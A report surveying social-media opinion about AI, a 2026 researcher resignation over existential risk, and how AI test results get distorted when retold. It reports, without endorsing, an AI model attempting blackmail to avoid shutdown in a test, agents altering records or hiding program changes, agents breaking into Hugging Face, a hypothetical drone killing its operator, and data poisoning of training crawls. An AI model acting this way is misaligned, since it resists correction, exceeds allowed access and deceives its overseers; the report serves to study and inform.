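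Claude 4 did well for similarly practical reasons. It arrived with the general release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, previously available only as a limited preview. The researchers read 100 posts from the topics that shrank after the release and found that 13 mentioned Claude Code, compared with 64 of 100 from the topics that grew.

DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception in the table, partly because so few people had been discussing the company before the release. Posts that mentioned only DeepSeek rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and many of the new posters were annoyed that the overloaded service kept failing. As with the early ChatGPT tweets, the group of people posting had changed, so the comparison doesn't show what the earlier posters thought of R1.

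A before-and-after comparison also cannot establish that a release caused the change. Other things happen in 46 days, the length Rahimzadeh and colleagues used for OpenAI, and far more in 131. Grok 3's owner, Elon Musk, was also a prominent political figure, and many posts about the model were about him. The result also depends on the starting point. GPT-5.1 looks like a recovery because the weeks before it were full of complaints about GPT-5, which might have faded without a new model. Comparing posts about OpenAI with posts about its rivals over the same weeks would be a better test, since it would filter out changes that affected all AI companies.

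The language model's labels also make Reddit look more opinionated than it is. In a check on 150 posts, human readers labelled 42 negative, 26 positive and 82 neutral, while the model labelled 51 negative, 34 positive and 65 neutral. The rise from 27% to 46% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the exact percentages are somewhat doubtful.

### Changes of subject and changes of mind

Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied trust instead of general sentiment. They gathered 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model classified 31% as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. People's reasons came mostly from their own experience of using AI. Distrust was usually about unreliable or incompetent answers. The model labelled about one in six distrustful posts as expressing a belief that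 AI has harmful or malicious intent, but that figure is rough because the models were poor at recognising this category.

Trust's lead over distrust in the full results is less certain than it appears, because distrust led by 979 to 812 among the 2,227 posts that people labelled and the researchers kept. The hand-labelled posts were probably not typical of the rest, since the model's errors don't explain the difference. In tests, it slightly overcounted distrust and undercounted trust, which should have reduced trust's lead. The 1% figure for mixed feelings is probably too low, because the model identified only 15% of the posts that human readers had put in that category.

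*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of change that the Reddit figures combine. The researchers used 18 search terms to collect 595,403 posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, between January 2023 and September 2024. They narrowed these to about 151,000 posts on AI's effects on society and labelled the topics and stance of each.

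| Topic | Negative posts |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 83.0% |
| Fairness and ethical responsibility | 67.6% |
| Privacy and data security | 63.8% |
| Long-term and existential risk | 62.2% |
| Credibility and transparency | 57.3% |

Posts about existential risk were less uniformly negative than posts about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and videos made with AI. More than a third of the posts about existential risk were neutral or positive. The largest topic on Weibo was work and productivity, with 37% of posts, most of them neutral.

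The overall share of negative posts about AI can rise when a topic that attracts many negative posts, such as deepfakes, becomes more common, even if people's views on each topic stay the same. Lai and colleagues removed this effect by calculating each month's negative share as if the mix of topics and search terms had stayed the same. The adjusted share rose by 0.3 percentage points over 20 months (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +2.5). They found no systematic shift in stance, but the topics did change. Posts about work became less common, and posts about education and emotional relationships with AI became more common.

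The scandal in this example is close to what happened in the last days of August 2024, when discussion of deepfakes surged on Weibo. Because "deepfake" was one of the search terms, the surge changed that month's sample as well as the public conversation. Researchers who ignored this could easily have reported that the Chinese public had turned against AI. The state also censors Weibo, so its posts are a poor guide to what people would otherwise say about government use of AI.

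Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not hold topics constant when they calculated the 19-point rise in negative posts about OpenAI, so some of the rise may come from users who once shared clever prompts and now mainly post when something breaks.

### Adopting and resisting AI on TikTok and YouTube

Studies of text posts miss the video platforms where many people most often encounter AI. *Memes > Doom* (2026) examines about 25,000 videos posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, with more than two billion views in total. The researchers transcribed the videos, used language models to label each one's stance and topic, checked the labels against human-reviewed samples, and watched many of the videos themselves. They call creators who use or show off AI "adopters" and those who object to it "resisters". Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about three to one.

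| Adopting videos | Share of views | Resisting videos | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

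Videos about existential risk made up 8% of those resisting AI. If resisting videos were about a quarter of all the videos that took a side, existential risk was the subject of roughly 2% of that total. Many of the popular videos about existential risk were interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher who warns about the technology, or summaries of what he and other well-known figures had said. Creators on TikTok and YouTube mostly repeated an argument that had started elsewhere, though some added their own interpretation, including one who described AI as demonic.

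Complaints about AI art came more from within TikTok, where artists share hashtags such as #noAI and #stopAIart, encourage viewers to commission human artists, and coordinate requests to have AI-generated work removed. In videos about jobs, creators often described losing work themselves and blamed somebody by name, such as Mark Zuckerberg. On TikTok, they talked more about manual and service jobs than about the office jobs that AI companies warn about.

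Readers commenting on *Memes > Doom* pointed out a serious weakness in the three-to-one ratio. An AI-made video of a dancing panda counts as adopting, but it shows how somebody made a video, not what they think of AI. One reader said that this mixes form with content. Another noted that the labels describe creators, while viewers may be complaining about slop in the comments, and that people also watch things they hate.

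Memes and effects make up 43% of the adopting side, so excluding them lowers the adopters' lead from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Excluding creative tools as well lowers it to about 1.3 to 1. These figures are rough because the topic shares are weighted by views, while the overall ratio appears to count videos. Still, most of the adopters' lead comes from videos in which people make things with AI, and fewer of the adopting videos argue that AI is good.

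The researchers warn that sentiment is a crude measure and that their result doesn't mean people feel positively about AI. They also searched for keywords connected with positive or negative feelings about AI, so they would have found more enthusiasm with a longer list of enthusiastic terms. The finding that playful and practical uses of AI are common on these platforms is more reliable than the precise ratio.

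### Different worries on different platforms

The studies cover different years and select posts in different ways, so the table below compares their main concerns and leaves out the percentages.

| Platform | Posts collected | Prominent complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2022–23 (Rauchfleisch and colleagues) | Tweets naming ChatGPT | The value of writing and art |
| Reddit, 2022–25 (Rahimzadeh and colleagues) | Subreddits about AI products | Lost features, unreliable answers, usage limits |
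| Reddit, 2022–26 (Zhang and colleagues) | Subreddits for and against AI | People on the other side |
| Weibo, 2023–24 (Lai and colleagues) | Posts on AI's social effects | Deepfakes, unfairness, loss of privacy |
| TikTok and YouTube, 2026 (*Memes > Doom*) | Videos for and against AI | Creative theft, deepfakes, lost jobs |

TikTok users are more likely to find AI-generated animals, advice on job applications or an artist telling viewers to pick up a pencil than frightened teenagers discussing extinction. People who follow AI researchers on X might expect otherwise, because they see resignations, arguments about test results and forecasts of when AI will outdo people at most work.

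Part of the reason is who posts. Among the early ChatGPT tweets for which Rauchfleisch and colleagues could identify the poster's job, computer programmers wrote the largest share (14%), followed by managers and graphic designers. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 with interviews of 57 people who work in AI. They describe three recurring arguments: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and how people should use it, including whether to slow or speed up its development. These questions come naturally to people in the industry, but a TikTok creator who has just lost a commission to an image generator has a more immediate concern about losing work.

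The format probably matters as well. A video can show an AI effect in two seconds, but with a forecast about the loss of human control, there is little to film except someone talking about it. This may be why existential risk so often appears on TikTok as a clip from an interview.

*Memes > Doom* includes no posts from X, so it doesn't measure the contrast with X directly. It compares its videos with the researchers' own impression of what AI insiders and politicians talk about. That impression is plausible, but a proper comparison would collect posts from all the platforms in the same weeks, with the same search terms, and label them in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between Twitter in 2022 and TikTok in 2026 may be due to the years rather than the platforms.

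People who never post are missing from all of these collections. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT users who had lost a favourite model had much more reason to write on Reddit than satisfied users did. Of the 175,246 accounts in Zhang and colleagues' data, 73% had posted only once, which suggests that most people who post do so rarely. Opinion polls can reach people who never post.

### Hostile forums and action against AI

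Zhang and colleagues looked for the angriest discussions of AI, collecting 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2026. Four were large general forums, such as r/ChatGPT and r/singularity. Fifteen of the others existed to oppose AI, four to support it and two to argue about it.

In the polarised subreddits, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The share was 35.6% in subreddits that support AI and 29.1% in those that oppose it, but this difference could be due to chance, given how much individual subreddits vary.

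The targets of toxic posts also differed between subreddits. In the general subreddits, two thirds of toxic posts attacked AI systems or the companies that make them. In the pro-AI subreddits, 67% attacked people who oppose AI. In the anti-AI subreddits, the largest share, 47%, attacked people who like or use AI, though in a few of these forums the toxic posts mostly insulted AI systems. Someone who joins an anti-AI forum because of a grievance against a company may therefore read many insults aimed at other users.

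A controversy seems to increase the number of posts in these forums but not the share that are toxic. In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, and users posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts in the polarised subreddits rose by 141% around that time, but the toxic share stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April. The toxic share had risen from 24% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and then levelled off, while the number of posts kept growing. A reader who sees far more angry posts during a dispute may wrongly conclude that the average participant has become angrier.

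Some people in these forums also try to do something about AI. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 posts that proposed, announced or seriously discussed an action or tool against it. They include several kinds of interference with the programs, called crawlers, that collect web pages for AI training:

- Image cloaking makes small changes to a picture that are meant to stop an AI system from learning an artist's style.
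- Crawler traps serve an endless supply of generated pages to waste a crawler's time.
- Data poisoning supplies text or code with deliberate mistakes, in the hope that a company will train on it.

In the polarised subreddits, 56% of the actions targeted crawlers or training data, and most of those involved image cloaking. Data poisoning made up under 5% of all actions. Users of the general subreddits were more interested in software that detects AI-written text, often because of schoolwork.

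These shares overrepresent actions that have a brand name, because the researchers first searched for known tools and actions, then had a language model read the results. From a random sample of the posts the search had missed, they estimated that it had found nearly all discussion of image cloaking and crawler traps but only 9% of the posts about opting out of AI training. The shares may also greatly understate how many people write to a politician or quietly cancel a subscription.

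Of the people who posted about an action, 27% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11% of everyone who posted, which makes the odds three times as high. But people who posted about actions also posted more in general, which gave them more chances to post something toxic. Among people who posted equally often, the odds were only 1.4 times as high for those who posted about actions. When the researchers also compared people within the same subreddit, the odds were about 30% lower for those who posted about actions. Among people who had done both, the toxic post came first no more often than chance would predict.

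Subreddits that direct more of their hostility at AI's supporters discuss cloaking, traps and poisoning more often, but within a given subreddit, the people who discuss these tools are generally calmer than other members. Many of their posts simply explain or ask how something works.

The two sides also act against each other. Members report opponents' posts, call for coordinated voting, and try to get AI-generated videos removed through copyright detection. In 2023, moderators of a subreddit against AI said they were banning AI's supporters by hand because the software that usually did it had broken down. Three years later, a member of a subreddit that supports AI asked why it didn't have a similar program. Such bans leave each forum with fewer people who might object to a false rumour about the other side. Kuran and Sunstein would expect a local availability cascade in this sort of group.

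A few people can account for much of the technical activity. Zhang and colleagues found that in r/PoisonFountain, a subreddit about one data-poisoning service, the service's developer wrote 54% of the posts whose author was known and 23% of the comments. Even in subreddits against AI, nearly half of the threads announcing a new tool of this kind contained some scepticism about it.

Zhang and colleagues found output from three of the tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on. After searching more than 443 million documents, they also found one page of it in a published training dataset. Standard cleaning methods removed only some of the output. The researchers didn't train a model on it, so they could not say whether it makes AI systems worse.

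## The Coxon resignation of September 2026: a case study

Existential risk is a minor subject in most collections of posts and videos about AI, and few people outside the industry notice when a researcher resigns over it. Jacob Coxon's resignation was an exception. Coxon, 27, had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, just after 5 p.m. in California, he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic.

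In his first post, Coxon accused the two AI companies he had worked for, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and urged other researchers to think about speaking up.

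### The first five days

Coxon had prepared the announcement. The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts quoted the thread within 15 minutes.

Then current Anthropic employees began to agree with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, replied 83 minutes after the thread began, according to the times encoded in X's post IDs. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior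 employees are, the more they worry.

The view count rose fastest during the first night. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* reported 86 million views on Wednesday morning, and Axios' *Scoop* reported more than 115 million later that day. The count had passed 150 million by Thursday afternoon, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026).

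| Time | Views of the first post | Share of the 25 September total |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, 8–9 September | About 76 million | 44% |
| Morning, 9 September | 86 million | 50% |
| Later on 9 September | Over 115 million | 66% |
| Afternoon, 10 September | Over 150 million | 87% |
| 13 September | 169 million | 98% |
| 25 September | 173 million | 100% |

Some reporters treated these views as a count of people. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *‘Gambling with our lives’: former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That is equivalent to four-fifths of Similarweb's estimate of X's daily mobile users.

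News of the thread also spread beyond X. Coxon gave interviews, including one with Anderson Cooper. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini, who covers AI, got a question about the "impending AI apocalypse" in a group chat with reporters who don't cover technology, which had never happened before.

### Politicians respond

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, responded on Wednesday by announcing that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though paddo notes that he was already drafting one. Lichtenberg reports that, within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty.

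Other members of Congress followed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reaction, describes a post by Democratic senator Mark Kelly telling Washington to wake up. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. President Trump told reporters that he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction.

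The politicians risked little by making these statements, and some already held the views they expressed. Still, the statements show that the thread gave both parties a reason to talk about extinction in the same week. Every statement with a known date came after the thread had received tens of millions of views, so the politicians were joining a dispute that had already spread.

### Amodei's essay on pacing

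On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He thinks this has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could seize control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

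His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

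Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an interview with CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), he accused the industry of having lied about AI's risks for too long, which lends some support to Coxon's complaint about how executives talk to the press. But Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that they agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in control.

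In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the same point from outside the industry. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay.

Coxon's thread probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay, published four days later, or at least the size of its audience. But Amodei may well have been writing it already. AI company staff had urged "deliberately pacing" AI development in July, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown just before Coxon resigned, and Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down.

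### Earlier warnings that spread less

Coxon's argument was not new, and more prominent people had made it.

| Event | Date | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | May 2023 | No comparable count |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours |
| Staff of AI companies sign a letter on pacing | July 2026 | More than 1,100 signatures, later 1,300 |
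| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 173 million views by 25 September |

Coxon's first post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and about 170 times as many as Sharma's. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Hinton, who announced his departure in The New York Times, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, which is at least as worrying as Hubinger's figure. Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki were among those who signed the July letter to ask the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

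The seniority of the person giving the warning doesn't explain the difference. The letter is the most useful comparison because it came only two months before the thread and far more insiders supported it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because signature counts can't be compared with view counts, and a carefully worded petition doesn't give readers a person to admire or attack.

### More views for each repost

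At one point, Coxon's first post had 131,400 reposts and 123 million views, about 26 times the reposts and 123 times the views of Sharma's. That was about 1.1 reposts per thousand views, compared with about 5 for Sharma's post. At Sharma's rate, a post with as many reposts as Coxon's would have had about 26 million views.

The repost rate fell as the post spread. By 13 September, paddo counted 164,000 reposts on 169 million views, so the 46 million views since the earlier snapshot had come with only 32,600 reposts, or 0.7 per thousand views. Hubinger's reply had an even lower rate. The copy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) shows 8,720 reposts on 37.2 million views, or 0.23 per thousand.

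X's ranking may have shown Coxon's post to far more people who had shown no interest in the author. Or news coverage and large accounts may have brought in a wider audience, which read the post out of curiosity and moved on. People who follow AI safety researchers presumably made up a larger share of Sharma's audience, and they tend to repost a safety researcher's resignation.

The rate falls as a post ages, so the timing of the counts could also matter, though it probably doesn't explain much here. Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 45 hours after it appeared, so the count of 123 million dates from before then. Sharma's figures cover 48 hours, but they are round numbers, and if the views and reposts were counted at different times, the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 5.

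The totals can't show whether ranking or a wider audience lowered the repost rate, because both would lower it in the same way. If 20 million of the 123 million views came from people who care about AI safety and reposted at Sharma's rate, they would account for 100,000 reposts. The other 103 million views would need a rate of only 0.3 per thousand to account for the remaining 31,400. The arithmetic is the same whether those views came from For You recommendations or from people who went looking after a television interview.

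### Testing the explanations

paddo's explanation for the reach is that the "building confirmed it". Earlier resignations had mostly met silence from colleagues, while this one drew agreement from Hubinger, Marks and others, which turned one man's accusation into a disclosure. The timing allows for this, since Hubinger replied early and his post had a huge audience of its own. But he may have replied because the thread was already spreading, and the July letter had put many more insiders on record without a comparable response. Perhaps the number and the phrase "kill all humans" did what 1,100 signatures could not. X's hourly record of views would show whether growth jumped after the 83rd minute.

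Forgone equity is easier to rule out as the main cause. Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, and therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI. Forgoing the Anthropic shares made him more credible to some readers, including Forlini, but the post already had two-thirds of its eventual views when Axios published that detail as a scoop. The detail can't have attracted most of those viewers unless they had learned it elsewhere.

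Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. On this view, the Hugging Face break-in and AI's recent mathematical results had made people easier to alarm by September. The resignations of Sharma and Leike fit this explanation because both came before the break-in. The July letter fits less well because it came afterwards. However, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did not publish its investigation of the break-in until 26 August, so people had more reason to be frightened in September than in July.

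Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to data centres. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned, and by September 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year. So more Americans were probably ready to think badly of AI companies. But most of the anger concerned electricity bills and land, and nobody has shown that opponents of data centres were more likely to read or repost Coxon's thread. X could check this by comparing users who had complained about data centres before 8 September with similar users who hadn't.

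Ranking must have played some part, but how much is unknown. The comparison with Sharma's post is also somewhat unfair, because X reported a ranking change for July, between the two resignations. Musk had a commercial reason to welcome an attack on two competitors, yet he called the episode a "psy-op", according to 虎嗅网's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by Ian Duncan. Determining the feed's effect would require X to release the number of views from For You, followers' feeds, quotes and search, and the number of separate accounts behind them.

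Luck is hard to test with a single thread, but it could have mattered a lot, because a small change in how many further views each view leads to can greatly change a post's total. Suppose each view of Leike's post had led to 0.90 further views on average. A post with the same number of starting views would need 0.9965 further views per view to reach 28 times the total. With three times as many starting views, it would need only 0.989. A better launch therefore means a post needs less luck, and Coxon's launch was good. It also happened to coincide with the release of a Joe Rogan interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts dangerous AI.

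Organised promotion has the best documentary evidence, but it has also attracted the wildest claims. The newspaper exclusive and the early quotes from policy accounts show planning. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the thread. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected it to go so far.

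Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, makes the case for something more deliberate in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members and donors give priority to existential risk. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from the movement's funds. Coxon also reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation close to the movement, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip".

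If the history is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, and readers who pictured a programmer suddenly taking fright were wrong. That doesn't show that an organisation directed the thread or paid for its reach. Many people in the same movement would have liked Leike's and Sharma's warnings to get 173 million views, and they had the same contacts and methods. Promotion can explain a strong first 15 minutes, but it doesn't explain well why this thread got more views than the others, unless someone finds spending that is visible only in X's records.

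The most plausible explanation is that a prepared launch and Hubinger's reply gave the thread a strong start with an unusually nervous audience, and that ranking and luck then spread it much further than anyone had planned. X's hourly data could still contradict my reading.

### What the sceptics disputed

Critics first attacked Coxon's experience. Some called him an entry-level employee who had spent six weeks at Anthropic. Coxon says he was there for four months, while paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, rejects the extinction warning but defends Coxon on this point, noting that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, not to study their safety, so he was better placed to report what colleagues believed than to judge whether they were right.

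That distinction matters throughout the dispute. Coxon's most quoted claim is about the beliefs of people who build AI, and the replies from Hubinger and Marks are good evidence for that claim but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, though not an outlandish one among researchers. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Duncan objects in an essay that the people who issue these warnings and the people who assess them belong to the same small social circle, and asks for declared conflicts of interest and outside checks. Agreement among several members of one circle should count for less than agreement among the same number of strangers.

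Marcus' own objection is that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, the forecast doesn't explain how it would go on to kill every human being, and he has never seen a convincing account of this. Lambert doubts an earlier step, that AI will make AI research accelerate out of control. He thinks AI may speed up the research, but people and organisations still limit how fast a laboratory can work, and models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning even when they are superhuman at mathematics. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. He also grants that the researchers he disagrees with have forecast AI's abilities better than he has.

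Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" and attributes it to the atmosphere inside the companies.

Others complained that there was nothing to investigate. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon's interview with Axios gives them some support. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. This is hard to reconcile with his first post, which declared that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that building the technology at all under such pressure is irresponsible. He does seem to mean that, but a regulator can't do much with it. Forlini thinks the lack of detail may have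 had one advantage, which is that other researchers could more easily speak without having to produce proof.

### From September to December

Republican politicians had grown more hostile by late September. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a way for AI companies to make money. Stan's *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that on 5 October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and called his comments "panic-inducing". The two criticisms are slightly at odds, because a company about to sell shares takes a risk when its chief executive frightens people. A campaign against safety advocates followed.

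Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, which a single percentage such as Hubinger's does not show. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

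Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, lists the five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Mowshowitz is frustrated that Amodei still opens by asserting that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The speed limit comes closest to what Coxon asked for in September, though Coxon had raised the possibility of pausing improvement altogether.

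## How AI test results and incidents change as they are retold

Anyone could read Coxon's seven posts in full, but few people read the documents behind disputes about AI tests. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages, and many of the people who argued about it in May 2025 had probably seen only a headline or a screenshot. In four well-known disputes, the first account of a test, incident or remark can be compared with the version that spread. Famous cases aren't typical, so these four show which changes can happen but not how common each one is.

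### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about an AI-controlled drone. Its job was to find and destroy targets, but it needed permission to strike from a human operator, who sometimes refused. In Stratton and Kehrt's retelling, the drone identified the operator as an obstacle and killed them.

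The story that an AI-powered drone "attacked" its operators was already wrong when it reached social media. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) traces the confusion to a blogpost by the Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference where the colonel, Hamilton, spoke. The society described his talk as an account of a simulated test, and a screenshot of its post spread on Twitter. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton's clarification: "We've never run that experiment".

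An Instagram video posted on the day of the correction described a drone in training that "had a mind of its own", according to Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. The story had begun as a thought experiment, had then been retold as a simulation, and now sounded like an exercise with real aircraft.

The correction was fast, and reputable publishers carried it. Full Fact and PolitiFact checked the claim, and the South China Morning Post put the retraction in its headline, *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. TWZ, a defence news site, added an update to its original story, but the web address still describes the drone going "full Terminator" in an Air Force test, so anyone who saw only the link would have got the old version.

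The correction is also easy to overstate. Tuquero reports that Hamilton still considered the scenario possible, although the Air Force hadn't tested any weaponised AI in this way. The retraction removed the only evidence that a drone had behaved like this, even in a simulation, but it didn't show that a drone wouldn't.

### Blackmail in a constructed test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a pre-release test in which Opus 4 attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down in an invented scenario. Fortune (2025) noted that headlines soon said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". "Resorted to blackmail" is accurate but incomplete, while "will scheme" turns behaviour in an artificial scenario into a prediction about how the model will behave in general.

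The technology publisher O'Reilly ran a more careful account, whose writer knew of no case outside research. Other researchers had also reproduced the behaviour, both in Claude and in other companies' models. Neither point caught on. A year later, Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, wrote that Claude had "blackmailed users as part of an experiment". There was an experiment, but the person Claude threatened was fictional, not a user. The headline of heise's *Anthropic finds answer* described the victims as software developers.

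heise's article also made a mistake in the other direction. It described the problem as "considered solved", because every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved full marks in Anthropic's test for this kind of behaviour. A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog is more modest. It refers to "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests, then describes other failures, such as an AI agent altering records or hiding a change to a program. Full marks on a known test are good news about that test, and weaker evidence about situations it doesn't cover.

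Fortune warned that the backlash could discourage other companies from being as open. Anthropic had found the behaviour itself and published it, and O'Reilly's writer thought most AI companies would have preferred not to publish. If publishing a bad result brings a company frightening headlines, its competitors have a reason to publish less, and readers may then assume that those competitors have had no bad results.

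### The Navier–Stokes rumours

In September 2026, people first exaggerated progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and then played down its solution. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

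On 1 September, staff at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The company later realised that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. It exaggerated their result, which solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the rumour, together with the strength of a new unreleased model, inspired it to try all the open Millennium problems. On 5 September, a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes.

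News that an OpenAI model had solved the full Navier-Stokes problem began circulating on X in the early hours of 8 September. It was correct, but people outside the company had no proof to check. Buckmaster and Alpöge had released their work on the Euler equations shortly before midnight, so a cautious reader could reasonably have thought the rumour was an exaggerated version of their result. OpenAI published its proof later that day, along with a version that the proof checker Lean had verified. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) appeared the same day, and its headline was accurate for a few hours at most.

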